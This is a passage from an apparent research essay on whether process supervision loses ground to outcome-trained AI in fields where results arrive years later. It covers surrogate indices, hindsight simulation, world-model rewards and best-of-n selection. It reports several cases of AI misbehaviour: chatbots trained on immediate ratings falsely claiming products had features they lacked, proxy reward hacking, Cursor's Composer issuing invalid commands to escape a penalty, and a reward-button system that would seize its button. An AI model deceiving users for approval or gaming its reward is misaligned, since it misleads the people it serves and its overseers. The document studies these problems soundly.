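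The policy would have given discounts to 21% of subscribers, with a projected gain of $40 per subscriber over three years compared with giving none (95% confidence interval $10 to $75). A second experiment in July 2019 covered about 95,000 subscribers and six offers, ranging from a thank-you email to a larger discount. It led to a policy with a projected gain of $30 per subscriber. The two policies' projected gains totaled $4–5 million. These projections came from the surrogate index itself, so they don't test its accuracy.

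For a proper check, Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis of the first experiment with a target of 18 months, because that revenue had already come in. They trained policies on different signals and valued each one using actual revenue:

| Training signal | Value in actual 18-month revenue |
|---|---|
| Surrogate index from 2 to 6 months of data | Better than giving no discounts |
| Surrogate index from 1 month of data | Not detectably better than no discounts |
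| Raw revenue from the first 1 to 6 months | Not detectably better than no discounts |
| Actual 18-month revenue | $8 per subscriber better than the six-month index (95% interval −$5 to $24) |

Raw revenue is a poor guide here because a discount reduces it immediately, while the benefit of keeping a subscriber comes later. A month of data isn't enough because it ends before the price goes back up.

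The last row estimates $R_{\text{outcome}} - R_{\text{proxy}}$, which determines how much delay reduces the performance lost to process supervision. If the difference is really about $8, a rival with a good surrogate loses little by not waiting, and delay reduces process supervision's disadvantage by equally little. But the interval also includes a loss of $24, and the comparison depends on only 28% of subscribers, because the two policies treated the rest identically. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, note that the comparison had low statistical power. Nobody has reported the same comparison for the three-year target.

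Large prediction errors could also be harmless in this task. Yang and colleagues show that a policy built on a surrogate index is optimal as long as the index gets the *sign* of the difference in outcome between any two actions right for every type of subscriber. If a discount would gain $5 and the index predicts $50, the subscriber gets the discount either way. With two possible actions, only errors that change the sign do harm. An adviser that can write any launch plan has many more ways to find one that the index gets wrong.

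### What technology companies have learned

Online companies have more experience with surrogates than almost anyone. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Most last between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published a study of how companies deal with this mismatch. It came out of a day-long workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed and revised a list of propositions. Their standard problem was to use seven days of data to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users six months later.

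The participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run, though its size often changes. At Pinterest, a new notification badge initially raised daily use by 7%, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. The participants also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself, such as this week's use as a guide to use in six months. They listed pricing, content quality and aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games among the areas where signs do reverse. The pricing exception may explain why early revenue was useless at The Boston Globe. Another possible reason for the difference is that the participants were mostly judging whether a surrogate led to the same launch decision as the long-term outcome, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

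*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that, at Netflix, conclusions from a surrogate index agreed with the two-month results about 95% of the time. That figure overstates how useful the index is, because about 79% of the tests showed no significant effect even after two months. If Netflix had launched every change with a significant positive effect on the index, the two-month results would have supported 79% of those launches, and Netflix would have found 65% of the changes worth launching. A rival trained on this signal would learn a lot but miss about a third of them.

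Most of the experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary user records. People with a lot of free time use a service heavily both this week and next year, so estimates from these records overstate how much an extra hour of use now will raise use later. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, several methods based on such records gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign. But few companies have enough long experiments to learn surrogates from, and the ones they have are unrepresentative because teams usually end an experiment early if its effect is very large.

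The participants also thought that surrogates work well only within one class of experiment, so an index learned from notifications could mislead a team working on rankings. All this is practitioners' considered opinion, and Sigerson and colleagues say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. A bicycle company faces a horizon twelve times as long as the one in their standard problem, and has perhaps five launches a year to learn from.

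### When the surrogate improves and the outcome worsens

In rare cases, an action improves the surrogate but damages the outcome, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. This happened when Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the rules that normally pushed down poor content. Removing the rules against clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the largest effect. According to Sigerson and colleagues, this group was more active by most measures after one month, with about 0.4% more views of posts. After two years, it was less active than other users.

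The same thing could happen to a bicycle company. Suppose that in past launches, each extra euro of first-year earnings came with four extra euros of profit over six years, because popular bicycles kept selling. The adviser now specifies a cheaper hinge, which raises first-year earnings by 500,000 euros. The index predicts 2 million euros of extra profit. In the third winter the hinges start to break, and the company loses 1 million euros overall. The index was based on bicycles that earned more because customers liked them, so it didn't apply to earnings gained from a cheaper part.

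Adding more surrogates can help. Clickbait would mislead an advertiser that counts only clicks, and Athey and colleagues suggest also measuring how long people stay on the seller's website. The hinge company could count early repairs, but somebody has to think of the right measure before the damage appears.

A surrogate can also mislead even when the action affects the outcome only through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this may happen if an unrecorded factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome, as free time does for users of a website. The index's estimate of the surrogate's effect then includes part of that factor's influence.

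Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, show how large this error can be and offer a way to reduce it. They used a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the participants at random into two samples, hiding the fourth-year results in one and the treatment assignment in the other. They then tried to recover the programme's effect on fourth-year earnings from employment and earnings in years two and three:

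| Method | Estimated effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full experiment | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Hung and Chen's method | $16.43 | $7.92 |

The standard index showed less than half of the effect. Young people in training earn less at first because they are in class instead of at work. In the historical sample, however, low early earnings are often a sign of lower ability, which also reduces later earnings. The index therefore treats the trainees' low early earnings as evidence against the programme, even though they partly reflect an investment in later earnings.

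To correct this, Hung and Chen used two background facts as indirect measures of ability and similar hidden traits: whether a person held a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. They included the certificate in their prediction rule and tuned the rule so that, among people with the same early results, its errors averaged zero for both native and non-native English speakers. Simply adding both facts to the standard index raised the estimate only slightly, to $7.30. The correction works only if the two facts relate to the hidden traits in the assumed way and the programme affects later earnings only through the surrogates. The 95% interval around its estimate of $16.43 runs from about $1 to $32, so the close match with the experiment may be partly luck.

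The bias matters more for a system in training than its size in one trial suggests. If a rival rewarded its adviser according to the standard index, the adviser would learn to avoid plans that give up early earnings for later ones. In fields where outcomes are slow to arrive, many of the best plans may do this.

### Rating advice after a simulated purchase

A developer who doesn't want to wait even a year can have a model simulate the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this for chatbots that give advice. Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of the answers as the reward. A person who rates advice immediately has to guess how well it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the evaluator sees a simulated outcome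 before rating the advice.

The main experiments took place in an imaginary shop. A customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose among three products or buy nothing. The chatbot has a table of the products' prices and features, which the customer can't see. After the conversation, a larger language model playing the customer decides what to buy. In ordinary RLHF it rates the chatbot right away, while in RLHS it is first told whether the product has the feature it needed. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 pairwise comparisons of conversations in this way and used them to train small open models.

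A separate score measured real benefit. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so buying a $500 television when a suitable one was available for $400 scored 0.8. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while this score fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to say that products had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and real benefit rose together.

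Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online, half of whom used each version:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning what they had bought (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

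People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. When people rate advice immediately, they judge it before seeing how it turns out. Most rivals in slow fields now use this kind of rating, so the result is a reason for caution, but it also suggests that simulation could improve the ratings a great deal.

However, this check against reality was limited. The study used real participants but fictional televisions, and the "outcome" was a fact in a table that the researchers had written. A simulator with access to that table can hardly get the outcome wrong, but no such table exists for a bicycle's profit in year six. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complicated causes over a long period.

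In their theoretical argument, they also assume that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. They argue that simulation then helps despite those mistakes, because the chatbot has nothing to gain by distorting the forecast. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that describes products it can't change. But the bicycle adviser proposes the price, the hinge and the market. If the simulator overestimates the profit from certain plans, training will reward the adviser for proposing them.

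### Replacing experiments with predictions

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes training a model to propose improvements to how other language models are built and trained. The obvious reward is the result of testing each proposal, but one trial of a modest 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 hours on a high-end processor. At that rate, a typical reinforcement learning run with 25,600 proposals would cost more than $16 million.

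Lin and colleagues instead used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol as a *research world model*. It read a collection of real experimental results and predicted how much each new proposal would improve on a standard set-up. This prediction was the main part of the reward for the proposer, a 27-billion-parameter model. The collection started with 100 results. Three times during training, the researchers ran real experiments on proposals that the world model rated highly and added the results. By the end, 200 real runs had supported rewards for roughly 25,000 proposals.

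The researchers then tested the proposer on tasks it had not trained on, running four of its proposals for real in each of 78 situations. In the 60 that involved ordinary language models, which write one word fragment at a time, its proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text. Before training, its proposals had increased the error by 0.008. GPT-6-sol, the larger model that graded the small proposer, reduced the error by only 0.006 when it made the proposals itself, even with 300 real results to consult. The proposer also did well on a family of models that the researchers had kept out of training.

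For comparison, Lin and colleagues also trained a proposer against a world model that kept its original 100 results throughout. They tested how often each world model could tell which of two proposals from its own proposer would work better, where guessing would be right half the time:

| World model | Early in training (step 16) | Late in training (step 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 100 results only | 72% | 37% |
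| Updated with real runs | At least 61% | At least 61% |

The fixed world model's predictions were useful at first but ended up worse than guessing. By then, its proposer had learned to propose the kinds of change that it overrated. One was a change to the training algorithm for NanoChat, a family of small models. The fixed world model predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on the reward scale, but the real result was a drop of 1.46. By step 64, this kind of change made up 79% of the proposer's suggestions for NanoChat, up from 30%. In the updated version, the first round of real runs revealed the error, and the share fell to 8%.

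When the researchers ran randomly chosen proposals instead of highly rated ones, the final improvement fell from 0.017 to 0.011. Highly rated proposals are the most informative to test, because if a rating is wrong, training is about to reinforce the error.

### Slow outcomes delay the corrections

Collecting the real results and predictions for this project took 343 hours, or about two weeks. If each result took six years, the three updates alone would take 18 years. The company could take the first 100 results from its archive, but the later ones have to come from plans the adviser has only just learned to propose. A rival in a slow field can therefore build a simulator of this kind and start training against it, but it has no quick way to find out when training has gone too far.

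A company could stop training its adviser early, while the simulator's ratings are still fairly accurate. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, a world model with a fixed set of 200 results, half of them chosen at random, still produced an average improvement of 0.015 by step 96, which is most of the gain from the updated version. But the researchers knew this only because they could run the proposals. A company that has to guess when to stop will either lose some of the improvement or risk training its adviser until the simulator's ratings are worse than chance.

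Surrogates have the same weakness. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between use after seven days and use after sixty, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day use rises but no longer predicts sixty-day use. The Boston Globe optimised less hard. Its policy chose only between a discount and no discount, for subscribers much like those in the historical data, so the index only had to be right about which was better. Surrogates come closest to the final outcome when the actions are few and familiar and the early measures capture the main ways they work. RL on open-ended plans soon fails all these conditions, because its purpose is to find actions that score better than the familiar ones.

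A rival could combine the two substitutes by updating its simulator with first-year earnings. Three updates would then take three years instead of 18, and they would expose any plan that fails quickly. They would miss the plan with the cheap hinge because its first-year results are good, and each update would add those results to the simulator as evidence in the plan's favour.

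## Does skill learned from fast feedback carry over to slow work?

The rivals considered so far all train on something to do with bicycles, such as old launches, first-year earnings or a simulated market. Another rival could instead train a model on tasks where real outcomes arrive within minutes, such as programming, mathematics, games and short business exercises, and then ask the model to plan a bicycle launch. This rival breaks premise 3, because it never trains on a proxy for six-year profit. If planning skill carries over well from fast tasks to slow ones, the wait for results hardly holds the rival back, and process supervision could reduce performance nearly as much as it would if results arrived overnight.

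### Moon landings and reward buttons

Steven Byrnes made this objection in a reply to Carlsmith about the moon landings. He argued that the people who went to the moon expected something good to come of it, such as status or a secure job, and worked out how to get there with the brains they already had. He thought Carlsmith's reasoning about distant results would also "prove" that nobody could decide to make a billion dollars and succeed.

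In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes explains how an AI system might do the same. The developers first let the system learn about the world, for example from videos. They then connect its reward to a physical button and press it a few times, so that the system learns to seek more presses. Its owner gives it a bank account containing $100,000 and promises to press the button after withdrawing $1 billion from that account. After the withdrawal, the owner waits a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants check for lawbreaking.

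Developers don't have to wait for that last press to train the system. The system plans for the distant reward, but developers don't need that reward as data, so the earlier estimates of how many cases and rounds outcome training takes don't apply. Byrnes accepts that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, needed millions of rewards to become very good at Go, but he considers this a weakness of AlphaZero and not a general limit on RL. Someone who has enjoyed one meal at a restaurant can book another table and work out which bus to take during roadworks, without having practised the trip.

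The owner doesn't need to be good at judging plans either, because anyone can check a bank balance. Byrnes calls this approach a terrible plan, since a sufficiently capable system would try to seize the button and get rid of anyone who might interfere. But a competitor might try it anyway, and it could be very profitable until it went wrong.

### What the argument assumes

The system needs a general ability to plan, including in unfamiliar situations where it gets only one attempt. Byrnes is describing "brain-like" AI that builds a model of the world and uses it to choose actions. In another discussion in 2025, he said that nobody had yet invented RL algorithms that could do this from little data and rare rewards. His argument is therefore mainly about future systems, and how far it applies to today's language models would have to be tested.

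The system also needs a goal that reaches years ahead. A system that discounts rewards by 1% a day would value a reward six years away at less than a billionth of the same reward today. Developers often train language models with no discount, but on tasks that end within minutes or hours, so the models aren't trained to pursue rewards that take longer to arrive. A model might still work towards a six-year goal just because a user asks it to.

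The moon landing involved more practice than Byrnes's example suggests. Before Apollo 11 landed in 1969, astronauts had practised docking in Earth orbit, and two crews had flown around the moon, one of them taking its lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Engineers could test engines and heat shields on the ground and use physics to predict how the parts would work together. A bicycle company has no comparable theory for predicting what customers will want in year six. Even so, fast feedback on the parts did help people succeed at the whole mission, which is roughly what a rival would be relying on.

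The billion-dollar example has a different weakness. Some people do make a billion dollars, but most who try fail. The loss of competitiveness depends on average performance, so a few famous successes are weak evidence of how well a planner does in a field where it has never trained.

Carlsmith's answer separates skill at long-term planning from having long-term goals. He was willing to assume that AI systems doing alignment research would have to make and follow coherent long-term plans. But he pointed out that judging whether such a plan is good doesn't require a long-term goal, since someone could do it in five minutes in exchange for a piece of candy. If he is right, a process-supervised adviser could use the same planning skill as Byrnes's system without having any goal six years away.

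### From mathematics to other kinds of work

Several groups have measured how well RL in one area carries over to another. In one of the more controlled comparisons, Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. They trained one copy on mathematics and rewarded correct answers. They trained another on open-ended chat, using a reward model based on human preferences to score its replies.

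| Training | Mathematics | Code | Win rate on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, rewarded for correct answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat, rewarded by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved the model's code as much as chat training did, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. On open-ended requests, mathematics training produced only about 45% of the improvement from chat training on one test and 71% on another. More data of the same kind apparently wouldn't have closed the gap, since an existing model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers won only 30.3% of the open-ended comparisons.

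A rival that relied on mathematics alone would therefore get some but not all of the benefit in fields where people want good plans and advice. This is a rough guide, because the model was small, each task was a single reply, and another language model judged the open-ended answers. Nobody acted on the replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advice would have worked.

Other studies found that transfer depends heavily on the tasks. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics improved performance on puzzles but often made models worse at code, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained in other areas, but improved at logic, simulation and work with tables mainly when trained on those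 tasks. The researchers suggest that models already know a lot about mathematics, code and science from their original training text, and that RL on almost any task helps them use that knowledge.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) suggests that skill may transfer unevenly because models use different mixes of reasoning steps in different areas. On its measure of this difference, where zero means the same mix, the score was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive tasks. A launch plan requires extensive knowledge of customers and suppliers, so skill in programming may prepare a model poorly for writing one.

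### From short tasks to longer ones

A slow project usually also involves more steps than a mathematics problem. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested whether practice on short problems helps with longer ones. They chained grade-school word problems together so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem, and they rewarded only the last answer. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved

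$$0.828^2 \approx 68.5\%$$

of the two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Further RL on single problems raised this to just 39.4%. Training on chains that gradually grew to five problems raised it to 58.5%. Keeping track of intermediate results seems to be a separate skill, which the model didn't learn from short problems.

The gradual approach carried over to chains slightly longer than those in training. Training on chains of up to four problems raised the model's accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.2%. Adding five-problem chains to the training raised it only slightly further, to 9.8%. A rival might similarly train a model on tasks that take an hour, then a day, then a month, and hope the skill transfers to tasks that take years.

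However, the chains were long only in number of steps, and the final answer still arrived at once. Six years of selling a bicycle may involve fewer decisions than a day of programming. Much of the difficulty comes from changing customers and competitors, and from mistakes whose effects appear much later.

### Ninety days at a wholesaler

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes the closest test of this difficulty so far, a simulation in which a model buys fresh produce for a wholesaler for 90 days. The model starts each day in a new conversation, with only its own notes from earlier days. In two-thirds of the tasks, restaurants that receive too little food order less in the following weeks. If deliveries to a restaurant fall 10% short for three weeks, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of that restaurant's orders.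 The model can prevent this by agreeing to cover any shortfall with emergency purchases, which cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

The test covered 16 leading models in 859 runs. A fixed buying rule earned an average of $6,412 per run, and only three models did better. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749, while a scripted version of expert practice earned $10,795.

The models often understood a problem without acting on it. In 323 runs by nine of the models, shortfalls could drive restaurants away. The models wrote down the connection between shortfalls and falling orders in 21.4% of these runs, but in only 3.7% of the 323 did they also protect all six restaurants within three days. The 3.7% figure understates how well they did, because some models had protected most restaurants early on. But they also failed to act on known problems in ordinary restocking. When broccoli had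 been out of stock for seven days, GPT-6 Astra recorded the shortage and then ran out on nine of the next ten days.

Bansal and colleagues then tried to teach Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, to do better. They restored stored runs from four businesses to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had the model continue each one four times to the end of the 90 days. A continuation earned a reward if it finished with more profit than the original run. The model therefore learned from consequences 5 to 30 simulated days away. The researchers tested it for the full 90 days on a business that it had not trained on:

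| Measure, over 12 test runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Runs that lost more than $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Times per run that the model withdrew protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The clearest change is that the model stuck to its policy of protecting every restaurant from the first day. It didn't discover that policy through training, because the policy was in its instructions in both tests. But this was very little RL, with only 64 continuations in total, and a rival could run far more.

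An earlier attempt in the same project is more worrying for a rival. It rewarded good daily restocking of single products, which gives much faster feedback. Daily scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell because delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared supply of cash connect each day's decisions to later ones. Training on a fast version of a job can therefore make a system worse at the slow version.

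### Simulated years and real weeks

Agents have also run businesses for longer simulated periods. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models managed a software start-up for 500 days, beginning with $1 million. Research took days or weeks to pay off, and customers who were unhappy about a mistake left some time after it. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended any run with more than $1 million, and a simple rule-based program beat all three. The developers of these models have since released stronger ones. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026), eight models ran competing companies in a shared market, and most had negative average returns.

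Models are improving quickly at some of these tasks. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine business, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, compared with $9,619 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from training on fast tasks such as code and how much from practice on similar simulations. Chen and colleagues also consider the original vending test and its successor less demanding, because the agent makes a narrow range of decisions in a mostly stable world. They add that a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for unrealistic promises.

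Andon Labs has tried real businesses too. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five online businesses. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000 of capital and no human help. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
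| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The model that sold nothing came first because it spent so little. A business rarely makes a profit in its first 77 hours, so these losses are weak evidence of how the businesses would have done over a year. They do show that if a rival trained its agent on such a short period, the agent might learn to do nothing.

AI managers have run physical businesses for longer. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that an AI manager spent over $16,000 at a Stockholm café, partly on setup, while the café took in $5,700 in its first month or so under the AI. The manager arranged permits and supplier accounts competently, but it forgot earlier orders and bought 3,000 rubber gloves. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop whose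 AI manager fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The AI had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself. Better memory tools might fix such failures without any training on slow outcomes.

None of these tests involves a delay close to six years. The longest covers 500 simulated days, and most consequences in it arrive much sooner. Today, a rival that relied on transfer alone would probably get a planner impressive at many parts of the job but unreliable over months. Its performance over years is unknown, and rapid progress on simulated businesses is a reason not to assume it will stay poor.

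### Can both sides start from the same model?

Transferred skill increases the competitiveness cost only to the extent that the rival has more of it. In the earlier example, the rival's bicycle adviser earned 8 million euros per launch and the process-supervised one 7 million. Suppose that starting from a model trained on fast outcomes adds 1 million to whichever adviser uses it:

| Who starts from the outcome-trained model | Rival | Process-supervised system | Cost |
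|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Both | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Only the rival | 9 | 7 | 2 |

If the skill were worth 2 million, the cost in the last row would be 3 million, the same as with overnight results. The case for a small cost in slow fields therefore depends on whether a developer can use outcome training elsewhere and still get the safety benefits of process supervision.

Shah accepts outcome-based RL on short tasks with checkable answers, so his position would allow a developer to train a model on mathematics and code first and use process supervision only for long, fuzzy work. Karnofsky's broad definition of process-based training also allows this, because a program can check a proof or run code in isolation, without the answer affecting the outside world. The definition would exclude training on sales or users' reactions.

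Safety researchers never agreed to avoid outcome training altogether. Shah recalled that many people at OpenAI preferred outcome training to process-based RL for safety reasons, because they didn't want training to put pressure on the model's written reasoning. He thought perhaps five to ten of the thousands of people at Google DeepMind were keen on process-based RL for safety. Kokotajlo thought mixing the two kinds of training would be bad, which might count against a shared starting model, though he didn't say whether he meant using one after the other.

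The main safety question is whether a model that learns to plan from outcomes also learns to pursue them in ways people don't want. Carlsmith's remark about the candy suggests that a developer could get a model with the planning skill but without the long-term goal. Fast tasks help here, because a ten-minute programming exercise doesn't reward a model for scheming over six years. But they can teach other bad habits. Cursor's Composer, trained in a system whose feedback arrived in hours, learned to issue invalid commands to escape a penalty. Later process supervision might not remove such habits, particularly if overseers don't know to look for them.

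A developer who concluded that outcome training was unsafe everywhere would have to get general skill some other way. Results from Yin and colleagues suggest this may be possible. Their chat-trained model never received a reward based on a correct answer, yet it came within a point of the mathematics-trained model on both mathematics and code. The gap was wider on the hardest competition problems, at 11.7% against 14.3%. This training also satisfies MONA's conditions, because each reply was a single step. However, much of the improvement may have come from bringing out abilities the small model already had. Nobody has shown that training on judgements alone could replace the much larger amounts of outcome training behind today's best agents, so a complete ban on outcome training could make agents considerably less capable.

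A developer that uses process supervision and its rival may start with the same model but not keep the same skills. Suppose the model has learned from other work that it helps to ask the people who use a product every day, and it proposes consulting the thirty couriers. The rival can let it do so, but further process supervision will teach the model to stop proposing this if the overseer still gives the idea a low score. The developer could reduce this loss by doing only a little extra training on bicycle launches.

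## When both sides train on proxies, how large is the remaining cost?

When an overseer gives the courier idea a low score, the developer loses less performance if the rival's training signal is poor too. Premise 4 is that judgements of individual steps are about as good a proxy as any the rival can find. If these judgements are somewhat worse, the developer still loses some performance, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of how much.

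### Choosing the best of a hundred plans

Suppose a bicycle company has $n$ launch plans, scores each one on some proxy and carries out the plan with the highest score. Suppose also that scores and eventual profits follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. A plan that scores 2 standard deviations above average then has an expected profit $2r$ standard deviations above average. The expected gain from choosing the top-scoring plan instead of a random one is

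$$\text{gain} = r \times \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)]$$

where each $Z$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution and the gain is in standard deviations of profit. With 100 plans, the expected maximum is about 2.5. If one standard deviation of profit is 1 million euros, the gains look like this (the correlations are invented):

| Basis for choosing the plan | Correlation with six-year profit | Gain in millions of euros |
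|---|---|---|
| Six-year profit itself | 1 | 2.5 |
| The rival's best proxy | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Judgements of individual steps | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If results came overnight, process supervision would cost 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 million euros per launch. With a six-year delay, it costs 1.25 − 1.0 = 0.25 million. The cost falls because the rival's gain halves, not because the step judgements improve. If the rival's proxy had a correlation of 0.9, its gain would be 2.25 million and process supervision would still cost 1.25 million despite the delay.

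The rival can also combine its proxy, say first-year earnings, with the overseer's judgements. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the best weighted combination has a correlation of about 0.59 with six-year profit. The gain is then 1.47 million and the cost is 0.47 million, nearly twice as much as before. A developer who uses process supervision can't do the same, because first-year earnings are a consequence of the steps. For the cost to reach zero, overseers would have to foresee nearly everything that can be learned from early earnings.

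### When harder selection backfires

According to this model, searching through more plans always helps. That is true only if the proxy's errors stay well behaved among the top-scoring plans, and over-optimisation happens when they don't. Suppose one plan in a thousand relies on something like the cheap hinge, which looks excellent after a year and does badly over six. Its first-year earnings are 5 standard deviations above average, so it beats almost any honest plan, but it ends up 3 million euros below the average profit. Suppose also that overseers ask about the hinge and don't fall for it. The average gains, in millions of euros, are then:

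| Number of plans | Rival's proxy, no trick plans | Rival's proxy, one trick plan in 1,000 | Step judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | −1.30 | 1.30 |

A set of 100 plans has about a 10% chance of containing a trick, and a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The rival's proxy has the higher correlation, but the rival does worse than process supervision once it searches through 100 plans, and it loses money when it searches through 1,000.

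These numbers are invented too, but the pattern is real. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection on a proxy gets stronger. It uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where the true reward starts to fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), language models wrote many solutions to each of a set of grade-school word problems, and a reward model picked one solution per problem. As the number of solutions grew, accuracy rose and then fell.

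Not every flawed proxy has this effect. A manager who overrates every plan by 1 million euros still ranks them correctly, so choosing by that manager's scores does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar example to show that the effect depends on how a proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that selection favours. The true result can keep improving, improve and then worsen, worsen from the start, or worsen before it improves. The paper also describes an experiment in which a changed prompt raised a model's score for matching the expected rationale from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the right vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects.

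Developers can limit the damage by selecting less aggressively. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that choosing the top-scoring answer is optimal by one standard measure with the right number of candidates, but is open to reward hacking otherwise. Its proposed alternative amounts to choosing at random among answers that score above a threshold. If the bicycle company chose at random from the top tenth of its 1,000 plans, it would pick a trick about 1% of the time and gain about 0.84 million euros on average, instead of losing 1.3 million.

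Somebody still has to set the threshold or decide how many plans to consider. With word problems, researchers can check the chosen answers against an answer key and see where accuracy peaks. A company waiting six years for profits can't make that check in time, so it could easily optimise its early measure too hard. A developer using step judgements could make the same mistake, because a bad plan can win an overseer's approval just as it can score well on an early measure. The remaining difference in performance therefore depends on how hard each side optimises its proxy, and it can favour process supervision.

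### What an auditor can't see

Byrnes argued in 2023 that some costs of process supervision remain whatever the rival does. In the version he considers, the only training signal comes from an auditor who occasionally judges one of the system's proposed steps before anyone carries it out. He thought the cost might be zero or even negative for the systems of the time, but expected it to become very large for future systems that have to figure things out over a long project. He was thinking of "brain-like" RL systems and warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models.

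He stresses that such a system has strange incentives. An employee who doesn't care about a project still has to face the boss at next week's meeting. Training rewards this system only for how its next step would look to an auditor, so the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone even reads the email it proposes to send.

Process supervision loses some performance because auditors lack context. Suppose an AI system is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This could be an excellent question, but an auditor would need to know a lot about the design and about metallurgy to recognise it. For training to teach the system to send this email, the auditor must prefer it to a thousand or a million others that look about equally sensible, not just find it reasonable. Byrnes suspects that good audits would repeat much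 of the project.

A rival that trains on judged products has part of this problem, since its judge may also lack the knowledge to tell a good design from a bad one. But the judge doesn't have to compare a thousand similar emails, because ordinary RL reinforces whichever emails led to designs the judge rated highly.

Process supervision also makes a system worse at seeking information. Byrnes imagines a system that says it is unsure about the rules for laser safety and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the system is really unsure, so the system learns to request the information an auditor would expect it to need, which may differ from what it does need. A rival trained on judgments of its finished products mostly avoids this problem, because ordinary RL reinforces the decision to buy the standard if it improves the design in a way the judge can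 see.

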